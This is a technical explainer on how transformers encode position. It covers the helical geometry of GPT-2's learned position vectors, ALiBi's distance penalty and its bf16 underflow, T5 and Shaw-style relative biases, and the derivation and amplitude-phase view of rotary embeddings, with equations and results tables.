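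Yedidia compared nine models, four from OpenAI and five that Stanford researchers trained with the same design on OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. Eight show a clear helix, while GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four OpenAI models, shows only a trace of one. The Stanford helices are shakier than OpenAI's, have more loops and leave more variance outside the three main directions. Dropping the first 100 positions also changes them little. Yedidia's only explanation for these differences is some unknown detail of training.

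### Separate directions and steady lengths

GPT-2's position vectors lie mostly outside the directions that its token embeddings occupy. In the discussion under the post, Yedidia shared a scatter plot in which the token embeddings have little of their length in the three main position directions. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that the largest cosine between a token embedding and a position vector is 0.15, and that the token involved is a glitch token, a vocabulary entry on which models behave erratically.

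The cosine alone is weak evidence that training separated the two. With 50,257 random vectors in 768 dimensions, one for each GPT-2 token, the largest cosine between any of them and a fixed vector would also be about 0.15.

Comparing whole subspaces is more convincing. The singular value decomposition of a table ranks perpendicular directions by how much of the table lies along each. About 30 directions capture most of GPT-2's position table, whereas the token table spreads over many more. These 30 position directions overlap heavily with the weakest token directions, along which token embeddings have very little length. If the two tables were unrelated, the position directions would cover about 4% of each token direction (30 out of 768). A small overlap with the strongest token directions remains unexplained.

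The main position directions also concentrate on about 40 of the 768 coordinates, so in this model adding the token and position vectors is close to concatenating them. The first layer's query and key matrices align with the strongest position directions, while the input matrix of its MLP is largely insensitive to them. At this stage, position therefore mainly affects where heads attend, although the architecture would allow the MLP to use it too.

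The position vectors also have regular lengths. Gibson plotted the lengths for GPT-2 small, medium and large and found only moderate variation after about position 100. Because the position vectors are nearly constant in length and nearly orthogonal to the token embeddings, the LayerNorm divisor $|e_i + p_i|$ varies almost only with the token. Position therefore hardly affects how strongly a head responds to the token, although the token still affects how strongly the head responds to position. Gibson suggests that training favours steady lengths for this reason, which is plausible, but the plots show only that the lengths are steady.

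### From similarity by offset to circles

If the dot product of two position vectors depends only on their offset, then $p_i^\top p_j = g(i-j)$ for some function $g$, and all the vectors have the same length because $|p_i|^2 = g(0)$ for every $i$. Sinusoidal vectors have this property by construction. GPT-2's vectors acquire it in training, and only approximately. Their lengths are not constant in the first 100 positions, where the helix also becomes irregular.

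The table of all these dot products is the Gram matrix $G$, with entries $G_{ij} = g(i-j)$. Its eigenvectors are what determine the shape of the curve. They are easiest to find if the $n$ positions form a ring, so that position $n-1$ is next to position 0. Take a wave $\cos\theta j$ that fits the ring a whole number of times and multiply it by $G$:

$$\sum_j g(i-j)\cos\theta j = \sum_k g(k)\cos\big(\theta(i-k)\big) = \Big(\sum_k g(k)\cos\theta k\Big)\cos\theta i$$

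The first step substitutes $k = i-j$. The second uses the angle-subtraction formula, whose sine part sums to zero because $g(k) = g(-k)$. The result is the original wave multiplied by the number in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector with that number as its eigenvalue $\lambda(\theta)$. The same calculation for $\sin\theta j$ gives the same eigenvalue.

PCA reads the coordinates of each position from these eigenvectors, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue. A cosine and its matching sine therefore place position $i$ at

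$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda(\theta)}{n}}\;\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta i\\ \sin\theta i\end{pmatrix}$$

which is a point on a circle. The best approximation to $G$ in a few dimensions keeps only the largest eigenvalues, so it consists of a few circles.

Real positions have two ends, so the waves are no longer exact. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) solves this case for a similarity that decays exponentially with distance. The components are still sines and cosines, with slightly shifted frequencies. If the similarity decays slowly, the first component completes about half a wave between the two ends, so it rises steadily from one end to the other and forms the slow drift of the helix.

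A small example shows how circles with offset-only dot products can look like a helix. Count $i$ from the middle of the text and let

$$p_i = (\cos\omega i,\ \sin\omega i,\ \sin\varphi i,\ \cos\varphi i)$$

where $\omega$ makes three full turns over the whole text and $\varphi$ only a third of a turn. Every vector has length $\sqrt2$, and the dot product is $\cos\omega(i-j) + \cos\varphi(i-j)$. The first two coordinates have a variance of 0.5 each, the third 0.29 and the fourth only 0.02. Three components therefore hold at least 98% of the variance, and a plot of them shows a helix. The missing fourth coordinate is what keeps the lengths constant. A helix with a truly straight axis would have longer vectors towards both ends.

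### What the derivation leaves open

Karkada and colleagues prove that similarities that depend only on offset produce waves. They prove this for word embeddings, where text statistics determine the Gram matrix $G$. For example, how often two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them, so the twelve months form a circle. Text statistics don't determine $G$ in this way for position vectors, so one would also have to prove that training makes their similarities depend only on offset.

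It also doesn't determine which waves are strongest. In the open-ended solution of Karkada and colleagues, slower waves always have more variance, so the top three components complete roughly half a wave, one wave, and one and a half waves, which together form a bent open curve. A coil with several loops needs a faster wave to be stronger than some slower ones, which happens most naturally when $g$ oscillates. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) found from the cosine similarities that $g$ does oscillate in GPT-2. But this doesn't explain the loops, because a similarity that oscillates with offset is nearly the same fact as a curve that loops.

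One possible cause of the oscillation is a shortage of dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how Anthropic's Haiku model represents the number of characters in a line of text. In the paper's idealised version, each count is similar only to its close neighbours, so a graph of similarity has one narrow peak. This peak is a sum of waves. Reducing the number of dimensions removes the weaker waves, and the remaining ones leave ripples on either side of the peak, called ringing. GPT-2's oscillations could be ringing too, but reducing the dimensions of a narrow peak normally keeps the slowest waves, which again makes several loops hard to explain.

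Smoothness alone also produces sinusoids. *Inducing Fourier Geometry* (2026) adds a training penalty that pulls together the embeddings of stars with similar temperature and surface gravity. The penalty contains no sines, but its minimisers at fixed total variance are sinusoidal modes, and the smoothest are again those with the lowest frequency. If GPT-2's training merely rewards similar vectors for neighbouring positions, it could arrive at sinusoids without any exact symmetry.

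A more direct explanation for the loops involves heads that look back a fixed number of tokens. A comment under Yedidia's post proposes that the helix lets a head do this with one rotation, possibly combined with a translation, that works at every position. The linear algebra supports the idea. Suppose that, within the three main directions, a single matrix $S$ takes every $p_i$ to $p_{i+1}$, so that $p_i = S^i p_0$. The eigenvalues of $S$ must then have magnitudes very close to 1, because an eigenvalue of 1.01 would magnify its component about 21,000-fold over 1,000 positions. A real 3 by 3 matrix has either three real eigenvalues or one real eigenvalue and a complex pair. Three real eigenvalues close to 1 give a curve without loops. In the other case, the complex pair turns the vector around an ellipse and the real eigenvalue, slightly above or below 1, adds a slow drift, which together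 make a helix. It is still conjecture that training favors such an $S$, and the row-averaging experiment below shows that GPT-2's best-known look-back heads do not depend on the table in this way.

*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* starts instead from the words that tend to appear at each position. The paper proves, under certain conditions, that different positions have different vectors at a global minimum of the training error. It then conjectures that the vectors grow further apart with distance whenever the positions' word distributions do, but proves this only in an approximation that treats training as nearly linear. GPT-2 fits the conjecture badly. The similarity between its vectors rises again at greater distances, and because the vectors have nearly constant length, this means they move closer together again. The conjecture could hold only if the word distributions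 also became more alike at those distances. Language models often train on text cut at arbitrary points, so the mix of words is nearly the same at every position and can explain little about how the vectors differ.

### Why the vectors don't form a straight line

An engineer might encode position as a single number, with $p_i$ growing along one direction. Yedidia expected something like this. A straight line would also make shifts easy, because moving a given distance along it is the same translation everywhere. Comments on Yedidia's post suggest that LayerNorm works against a straight-line encoding.

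LayerNorm removes a vector's length, so a head can use position only through the vector's direction. Let $u$ be a unit vector along the line and write the stream vector as $e + su$, where the token embedding $e$ is orthogonal to $u$ and $s$ grows steadily with position. Its angle from $e$ is $\arctan(s/|e|)$. One step along the line changes this angle most at $s = 0$ and only a tenth as much at $s = 3|e|$, where the position component is also three times as long as the token embedding. Neighbouring positions far along the line are therefore hard to tell apart.

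A shorter line avoids this problem but puts its 1,024 points closer together. Looping the line lets the points spread out without making any vector longer. Three turns around a circle of radius 1 have a length of about 18.8, compared with 2 for a straight line across it, so neighbouring positions can be about nine times as far apart. One commenter concludes that the natural shape is a circle for short texts and a stretched circle for long ones, because a circle with too many turns would put distant positions in the same place.

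A simpler argument, from another comment, is that a line is just a helix with no curvature, so training would produce a line only by coincidence. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is backed by a proof or an experiment. Training small models with and without LayerNorm and comparing their position tables would directly test the first argument.

### How general is the helix?

The helix doesn't require a deep network or MLPs. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows the same shape in a model with two layers and no MLPs. The dot products between that model's position vectors first fall with offset and then oscillate. Its early position vectors are longer than the later ones, and positions 0 and 1023 are again exceptional. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes a helical structure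 in GPT-2 Large that extends beyond three dimensions.

Other models with learned position vectors are less consistent. Luo and Love compared GPT-2 with two families of Meta models, OPT for general text and Galactica for scientific papers. They averaged the cosine similarity between position vectors at each distance apart.

| Models | Parameter counts with periodic similarity | Parameter counts without it |
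|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | all four sizes | none |
| Galactica | 125 million, 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion, where a plainer decline appears |
| OPT | 350 million | 125 million, 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion |

The similarity between GPT-2 XL's position vectors is periodic here, although Yedidia saw no clear helix in them. Both results can hold because the similarity uses all the dimensions of the vectors, while the helix plot shows only three.

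Size alone can't explain the table, since the periodic OPT model lies between two sizes that are not periodic. Training data matters as well. CodeParrot, a pair of GPT-2-style models for Python code, has patterns unlike those of GPT-2 at either size. Luo and Love also trained GPT-2 small models on neuroscience articles with the text in normal, reversed or permuted order. In all three, similarity falls weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, becomes negative and returns to zero, so that pattern evidently doesn't require ordinary word order. These models resemble sinusoidal vectors mostly in that similarity declines with distance, and only some of them show the repeated oscillation.

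Encoders, which read text in both directions, also differ among themselves. A 2023 study by Yamamoto and Matsuzaki found sinusoid-like waves in the learned position vectors of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. According to Kamoda and colleagues, these waves help attention heads give high scores to nearby tokens. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports that in an encoder with ordinary added position vectors, the first two components hold only 23.4% of the vectors' variance and consist mainly of fast oscillations. When position had its own 48 dimensions, two components held 94.1% of the variance. Nearly all their spectral power was in the four slowest bins of a cosine transform, whose waves complete at most one and a half cycles over the whole input. A decaying similarity predicts these slow waves, which lack GPT-2's extra loops.

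The transformer design therefore permits a helix but doesn't force one. Halvdansson's small story model also supports this, since its vectors changed much less smoothly than sinusoids. Smooth, slow variation seems to be more common than a helix, which is one form of it that GPT-2's training reliably produces.

### Do attention heads use it?

Kamoda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the first layer of GPT-2 small uses position. GPT-2 adds a learned constant $b_Q$ to every query, which gives the attention score two terms besides the four that come from tokens and positions. One of them, $b_Q^\top W_K p_j$, depends only on the position of the key. In the two heads they show in detail, it rises almost linearly with $j$, except at the first and last few positions. This rise favours recent tokens because the causal mask removes everything after the query. The position-position term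 oscillates, though it too is highest for nearby keys.

These two terms look like the drift and the loops of the helix, although Kamoda and colleagues did not trace them to its components. After the softmax, attention is concentrated on nearby tokens and the waves have almost vanished, so the loops have little effect on these heads' attention to distant tokens. This fits the idea that the oscillations are a by-product. On real text, one of the two heads, head 7, behaved as predicted from its weights. In the other, each token mostly attended to itself because the head's token-token term was much stronger. Removing the terms one at a time showed that the two mixed terms matter less than the others, which gives some support in GPT-2 to Ke and colleagues' objection to mixed terms in BERT.

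A term that is exactly linear in $j$ affects attention only through the distance $i-j$, since $cj = ci - c(i-j)$ and the softmax cancels $ci$. GPT-2 as a whole, however, also depends on absolute position. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) reports that shifting all position indices by the same amount drastically changes attention patterns in every layer of GPT-2 small and medium, while RoBERTa is much more robust to such shifts.

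Yedidia later tested more directly how GPT-2 small uses the table, by replacing each group of neighbouring rows with their average, so that every position in a group had the same vector. The model's output hardly changed with groups of 5, 10 or 20, and performance began to break down only at about 50 or 100. On a prompt where the correct next word depended on the order of *apple* and *orange*, the model still gave the right word a probability above 99%. Even the heads that attend to the previous token kept their patterns, including the sharpest one, head 11 in layer 4 (counting from 0). These heads evidently don't find the previous token by looking up its exact row.

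However, the averaging leaves the helix almost intact. If one loop takes 300 tokens, averaging ten neighbours on the circle keeps 99.8% of the radius, averaging 50 keeps 95%, and averaging 100 keeps 83%. Averaging small groups removes the differences between neighbours but preserves the approximate place in the text. The experiment shows that GPT-2 can work without the table's fine detail, and the breakdown with larger groups suggests that it needs the coarse shape. In the first two layers, only heads 4 and 7 of layer 0 seemed to depend much on the detail. Kamoda and colleagues found that the same two heads link the pieces of split words, such as *sap* and *iens*, a task where adjacent positions matter.

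The fine positional detail can instead come from the causal mask, through what early heads write into the residual stream. In another test, Yedidia left the position table unchanged but stopped every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted the attention pattern of head 11 in layer 4, which shows that the head relies on what earlier layers write.

By layer 2, the position-dependent part of the residual stream forms a different helix from the one in the table. Averaging this later helix in groups of ten severely damaged head 2 in layer 2, another previous-token head, but hardly affected head 11 in layer 4. Head 2's query points along the curve, so on a circle of radius $r$ the score rises by about $r^2\omega$ per token. If the query pointed straight at a position instead, the next position would score almost the same, only about $r^2\omega^2/2$ lower.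 With 300 tokens to a loop, $\omega$ is 0.021, which makes the first difference some 95 times the second. Pointing along the curve would give later tokens the highest scores, but the causal mask removes them. The head also gives a low score to any token that matches the current one, which rules out the current token itself and leaves the previous token with the highest score. This method fails when a word occurs twice in a row, because the head also avoids the first occurrence.

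## What does ALiBi add to the attention score?

ALiBi builds a preference for nearby tokens into every head and uses no position vectors, whereas GPT-2's heads have to learn this preference from the position table. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced ALiBi so that a language model trained on short texts could also handle longer ones.

### The penalty and its slopes

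An ALiBi head computes its queries, keys and values in the usual way, then subtracts a penalty from each score before the softmax. For $j \le i$, the attention weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_h} - m(i-j)\big)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp\big(s_{il}/\sqrt{d_h} - m(i-l)\big)}$$

Each head has its own slope $m$, which stays fixed during training. A model with eight heads uses the slopes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With $n$ heads, the first slope is $2^{-8/n}$ and each later slope is the previous one times $2^{-8/n}$, so the slopes for 16 heads range from about 0.71 to 1/256.

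Press and colleagues found these values by trying about ten sets by hand. The best sets had slopes between 0 and 1, with more of them close to 0. Trainable slopes did not extrapolate well to longer texts. Randomly drawn slopes sometimes did, but their results varied widely.

The exponential of a sum is a product, so before normalisation each weight has two factors:

$$\exp\big(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_h}\big) \times e^{-m(i-j)}$$

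The first factor depends on the content of the two tokens, and the second depends only on the distance between them. The distance factor varies widely between heads.

| Distance | Slope 1/2 | Slope 1/16 | Slope 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 64 | $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| 512 | $7 \times 10^{-112}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.14 |

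In the earlier example *dog bites man*, the exponentiated scores for the query *bites* were 3 for *dog* and 1 for itself, which gave weights of 0.75 and 0.25 under a causal mask. A slope of 1/2 multiplies the 3 by 0.61, which changes the weights to 0.65 and 0.35. Content can still outweigh distance if the difference in scores is large enough. For a key eight tokens back to get as much weight as the current token, its scaled score must be higher than the current token's by 4 at slope 1/2, but by only 0.03 at slope 1/256.

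We can also read the distance factor as a probability. Suppose we cut the text at random, with probability $1 - e^{-m}$ between any two neighbouring tokens. The chance that no cut separates tokens $i$ and $j$ is then $e^{-m(i-j)}$. *Positional LSH*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a similar idea to speed up ALiBi. It treats the bias matrix as the average of many random masks that each divide the text into blocks.

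### One extra key coordinate

The penalty appears to need both positions. But $-m(i-j) = -mi + mj$, and the softmax cancels $-mi$ because it is the same for all of a query's keys:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_h} + mj\big)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp\big(s_{il}/\sqrt{d_h} + ml\big)}$$

Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Attention Goes Blind* that a widely used implementation of BLOOM computes the bias in this form. Without a causal mask, the term $mj$ would make every query favour the end of the text. An encoder therefore needs a penalty on $|i-j|$, which does not split into a query part and a key part.

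An ordinary dot product can produce the same scores if the query and the key each have one more coordinate:

$$\hat q_i = \begin{pmatrix} q_i \\ m\sqrt{d_h} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat k_j = \begin{pmatrix} k_j \\ j \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\hat q_i^\top \hat k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + mj$$

The new query coordinate is a constant, and the new key coordinate is the key's position index. Neither comes from the residual stream. The values have no such coordinate, so the head doesn't write them back to the stream, and its output is still $\sum_j a_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$.

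The two GPT-2 heads with a nearly linear position term instead get $j$ from $p_j$ in the residual stream, where it is also available to the value matrices and the MLPs.

*FlashBias* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes attention faster by appending the coordinates $(1, i)$ to the query and $(-j, 1)$ to the key. The dot product of these pairs is the distance $i - j$. For a text of 2,048 tokens, these coordinates replace a bias matrix of about 4.2 million numbers with 8,192, so the processor reads much less from memory. The method needs two coordinates per vector because it reproduces the whole bias, including the part that the softmax cancels.

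### The positional kernel

If all the content scores of a query were equal, its attention weights would be the softmax of the bias alone. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, calls this distribution the positional kernel. With $\kappa_{ij}$ for the kernel and $c_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_h})$ for the content factor, ALiBi's weights are

$$\kappa_{ij} = \frac{e^{-m(i-j)}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{-m(i-l)}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\kappa_{ij}\, c_{ij}}{\sum_{l \le i} \kappa_{il}\, c_{il}}$$

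Far into a long text, the kernel at distance $\delta$ is close to $(1 - e^{-m})\,e^{-m\delta}$. At slope $m = 1/2$, the current token gets 39% of the weight and the latest eight tokens together get 98%. At slope $m = 1/256$, the latest eight get only 3%, and it takes about 177 tokens to reach half.

This kernel is the same for every text and every query token, and so is the one from T5's learned bias, because both schemes add a number that doesn't depend on the tokens. Added position vectors are harder to separate from content, because LayerNorm makes the positional part of a key depend on the key's token. The query also contains information about its own token, so different query tokens can have different kernels.

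Gibson therefore approximates GPT-2 small's kernels by replacing the LayerNorm divisor $|e_j + p_j|$ with estimates, so that the key splits into a content part and a position part. In six first-layer heads, the approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to different positions. The near-orthogonality and steady lengths of GPT-2's position vectors keep the error this small. The resulting kernels are local, slowly decaying or nearly uniform, and depend mostly on distance. GPT-2 has thus learned a range of kernels fairly similar to the range that ALiBi's slopes produce.

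RoPE has no such kernel in general, because its rotations can change which of two tokens a head attends to more, depending on position. In Gibson's example, a head attends more to one token at even positions and more to the other at odd positions. A preliminary look at Pythia, a family of openly available models that use RoPE, could not rule out this behaviour.

Even for ALiBi, the kernel captures all of a head's positional preference only in the first layer. In later layers, the content factor $c_{ij}$ comes from residual stream vectors that earlier heads have changed. These vectors can carry positional information, as researchers have found in BLOOM.

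The kernel also describes only one layer at a time. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to find how much each original token contributes. Take three tokens with equal content scores and a slope of 1/2. In a single layer, the third token attends to the first, second and third with weights of 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. After two layers, their contributions to the third position are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.26, so the first token now contributes most. The first token reaches the third both directly and through the second, while the mask prevents later tokens from influencing earlier ones.

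Wu and colleagues prove that, with the causal mask alone, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. In their experiments, a distance penalty partly counteracted this. The proof covers attention-only networks without residual connections. Real models add each layer's output to the existing vector, which preserves more of a token's own content.

### A learned number for each offset

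T5's learned bias has 32 numbers for each head, one per range of offsets, and all layers share them (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). The ranges widen with distance, up to an offset of 128. Beyond that, a single layer cannot tell distances apart, but later layers can cover longer distances by combining information from earlier ones.

*Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023) gives the exact rule for T5's encoder. A key at distance $\delta$ to the left uses number $\delta$ if $\delta < 8$, and otherwise the number

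$$\min\left(15,\; 8 + \left\lfloor 8\,\frac{\log(\delta/8)}{\log(128/8)} \right\rfloor\right)$$

Distances 46 to 63, for example, share one number. The formula reaches its maximum of 15 at distance 91, so all distances from 91 on share that number, although the stated limit is 128.

A learned bias can take shapes that ALiBi's cannot. If a T5 head gives offset 1 a much larger bias than the other offsets, it attends to the previous token whatever the words are. ALiBi's kernel always peaks at the current token. An ALiBi head could give a low content score to any token that matches the current one, as head 2 in layer 2 of GPT-2 does. But if the remaining tokens have equal content scores, the previous token still gets only 39% of the attention at slope 1/2. To attend more sharply, the head needs more information from the residual stream.

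### Distance vectors in the values

T5's scheme simplifies an earlier one, in which each distance has whole vectors instead of a single number. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, add a learned vector $r^K$ to each key and another, $r^V$, to each value. Both depend on the offset $j - i$, and all offsets beyond a chosen limit share the same pair of vectors. The score and the average of the values become

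$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top\big(k_j + r^K_{j-i}\big), \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j + \sum_j a_{ij}\, r^V_{j-i}$$

The key vectors affect only the scores. Unlike ALiBi's penalty, their contribution $q_i^\top r^K_{j-i}$ depends on the query, so a head could favour different distances when the query token is a verb than when it is a full stop. The value vectors enter the residual stream. If a head attends entirely to the token three places back, it writes $W_O(v_{i-3} + r^V_{-3})$, and later layers can use the $W_O r^V_{-3}$ term to tell how far away the copied token was.

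Shaw and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on English-German translation. They measured quality in BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human ones.

| Distance vectors in | BLEU |
|---|---|
| keys and values | 25.8 |
| keys only | 25.8 |
| values only | 25.3 |
| neither | 12.5 |

Adding distance vectors to the values brings no improvement when the keys already have them, which agrees with the tests of Tsai and colleagues. But adding them only to the values restores nearly all the lost quality. A head's output then still indicates where the copied tokens were, and the next layer can use this information. Position information in the residual stream can therefore substitute for position information in the scores, at least for translation. Shaw and colleagues caution that other tasks might need distance vectors in the values.

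ALiBi, T5 and RoPE all keep explicit position out of the values, and Press and colleagues suspect that this helps with texts longer than those in training. They trained otherwise identical models on 512-token pieces of Wikipedia text and tested them on longer pieces. The sinusoidal model's predictions improved for only about 20 extra tokens, RoPE's for 200 and T5's for 600. The ALiBi models improved up to about twice their training length and still performed well at 10,000 tokens. This ranking fits their suggestion, but keeping position out of the values can't be the whole explanation, because RoPE and T5 both do so and still differ by a factor of three.

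Because ALiBi extrapolates, it can also be trained on shorter texts, which takes less time and memory. Press and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter ALiBi model on 1,024 tokens at a time, and it matched a sinusoidal model trained on 2,048 when both were tested at 2,048. The ALiBi model trained 11% faster and used 11% less memory. T5's bias extrapolated too, but in their implementation it at least doubled the training time, which cancelled the time saved by using shorter texts.

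### When the weights round to zero

In bf16, a 16-bit format common in training, $e^x$ rounds to exactly zero once $x$ falls below about −92. ALiBi's penalty grows with distance without limit, so every head eventually gives distant tokens zero attention weight. Schröder and colleagues call a head blind to these tokens. Rewriting the bias as $+mj$ doesn't help, because implementations subtract the largest score before taking exponentials.

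For a model with 16 heads, Schröder and colleagues give blindness distances of 124 tokens for the steepest slope and 22,358 for the flattest, assuming content scores of zero. These distances correspond to an exponent of −87.3, where stored numbers begin to lose precision. Their stated threshold of −92.2 would give 131 and about 23,600. They report that 36.6% of the weights have crossed the threshold at a distance of 2,048 tokens, which matches the average over all heads for the last query in a text of that length.

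The fractions of zeros measured in trained versions of BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT closely resembled the predicted ones. All three models still predicted text well at lengths somewhat beyond the 2,048 tokens used in training. Their predictions got worse on longer text, but this decline had no apparent correlation with the number of zeros.

To test the effect more directly, Schröder and colleagues trained 148-million-parameter models with different penalties, three models per penalty. In the passkey test, a model must repeat a password after a stretch of filler sentences. In the needle test, the password is hidden in a real document. Each score is the area under the accuracy curve, with a maximum of 1, calculated separately for distances up to the training length of 2,048 tokens and for distances from 2,048 to 4,096.

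| Scheme | Passkey, up to 2,048 | Passkey, beyond | Needle, up to 2,048 | Needle, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default ALiBi | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Flatter slopes, no blindness before 2,048 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Default slopes, penalty limited to 87 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Penalty $m \log(\text{distance} + 1)$ | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| RoPE | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

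Limiting the penalty to 87 is the cleanest test because it prevents the zeros and leaves nearer tokens unaffected. The resulting scores differ from those of default ALiBi by no more than the variation between training runs. Rounding to zero therefore seems to do little harm by itself. A weight of $e^{-87}$, or about $10^{-38}$, is also far too small to affect the output.

Schröder and colleagues suggest that the exact zeros may matter more in training, since a tiny weight still passes on a gradient. But the softmax multiplies the gradient by the weight, so this gradient would be negligible too. The linear penalty itself stops steep heads from using distant tokens, and a more precise number format would not change this.

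The logarithmic penalty replaces the exponential distance factor with $(\delta + 1)^{-m}$, which at distance 8 and slope 1/2 is 0.33 instead of 0.018. This greatly improves recall of distant passkeys but lowers needle scores well below the default's. Flatter slopes also improve passkey recall and lower needle scores, probably because the model loses the steep heads that concentrate on nearby tokens.

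All these models performed similarly on standard benchmarks. The clearest drawback of the zeros is wasted computation. In a 2,048-token text, 88.3% of the pairs lie outside the 124-token range of the steepest head, but ordinary implementations still compute their scores.

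## How do rotary embeddings change a head's query-key matrix?

ALiBi applies the same penalty at a given distance whatever the two tokens are. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoPE, whose rotations make the effect of distance depend on the query and the key.

### From two absolute positions to one offset

Su and colleagues start from a requirement. Let $f_q(x_i, i)$ and $f_k(x_j, j)$ be the query and key after some positional treatment. Their dot product should depend on the two contents and on the offset, but not on $i$ and $j$ separately:

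$$f_q(x_i, i)^\top f_k(x_j, j) = g(x_i, x_j, i-j)$$

For two-dimensional queries and keys, one can solve this by describing each vector by its length and angle. When $i = j$ the offset is zero, so the product of the lengths and the difference between the angles must be the same at every position. The encoding must therefore rotate every query and key at position $i$ by the same angle $\varphi(i)$, whatever the token. This angle must also change by the same amount from each position to the next, because a given query and key have the same dot product at offset 1 throughout the text. If $\varphi(0) = 0$, then $\varphi(i) = \omega i$ for some constant $\omega$.

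The requirement leaves more freedom in the lengths of queries and keys. Position could stretch all keys and shrink all queries by matching factors, and the product of the lengths at $i = j$ would still be constant. Su and colleagues choose constant lengths. EleutherAI's 2021 post *Rotary Embeddings* applies the same function to queries and keys in its derivation, which rules out the stretching.

A researcher at the trading firm Jane Street worked out the other possibilities in a blog post. If the treatment is linear and continuous and only the offset matters, the matrix $A(\delta)$ between query and key at offset $\delta$ satisfies $A(\delta + \delta') = A(\delta)A(\delta')$. It must then be a matrix exponential $e^{\delta B}$ with a fixed $B$. With $B = 0$ the scheme is NoPE, and suitable choices of $B$ give pure rotations or rotations that shrink with distance. RetNet and Mamba-3, two recent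 sequence models, use the shrinking kind. Even ALiBi belongs to this family if every query gets two extra coordinates $(-m, 0)$ and every key gets $(0, 1)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -m & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \delta \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = -m\delta$$

For longer vectors, RoPE divides the $d_h$ coordinates into pairs, called rotation planes, and gives each plane its own frequency. The complete rotation for position $t$ is

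$$R(t) = \begin{pmatrix} R_0(t) & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & R_{d_h/2-1}(t) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_r(t) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega_r t & -\sin \omega_r t \\ \sin \omega_r t & \cos \omega_r t \end{pmatrix}$$

with $\omega_r = 10000^{-2r/d_h}$, the sinusoidal formula with $d_h$ in place of $d$. A head with 128 coordinates has 64 planes. The fastest repeats every 6.3 tokens and the slowest about every 54,400.

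Transposing a rotation reverses it, so $R(i)^\top = R(-i)$, and successive rotations add their angles. The score is therefore

$$s_{ij} = \big(R(i)\,q_i\big)^\top \big(R(j)\,k_j\big) = q_i^\top R(-i)R(j)\,k_j = q_i^\top R(j-i)\,k_j$$

If $q_i$ and $k_j$ are fixed, the attention score depends on the two positions only through their offset. However, the model computes $q_i$ and $k_j$ from the residual stream, and Ruscio and colleagues found that in trained RoPE models this stream carries traces of absolute position from other sources.

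### Amplitude and phase

The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. In plane $r$, let the unrotated query have length $|q_i^{(r)}|$ and angle $\alpha_r$, and let the unrotated key have length $|k_j^{(r)}|$ and angle $\beta_r$. After the rotation their angles are $\alpha_r + i\omega_r$ and $\beta_r + j\omega_r$. The score is the sum over planes

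$$s_{ij} = \sum_r A_r \cos\big((i-j)\,\omega_r + \phi_r\big), \qquad A_r = |q_i^{(r)}|\,|k_j^{(r)}|, \qquad \phi_r = \alpha_r - \beta_r$$

The architecture fixes the frequencies, while the contents of the two tokens determine each plane's amplitude $A_r$ and phase $\phi_r$. The amplitude determines how much the plane can change the score for this pair of tokens, and the phase determines the distances at which the plane raises it.

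A head with four coordinates has the frequencies 1 and 0.01. Let the query be $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and compare three keys.

| Key | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 3 | Offset 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0)$ | 2.00 | 1.54 | 0.01 | 1.96 |
| $(-0.990,\ 0.141,\ 1,\ 0)$ | 0.01 | 0.58 | 2.00 | 0.01 |
| $(0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

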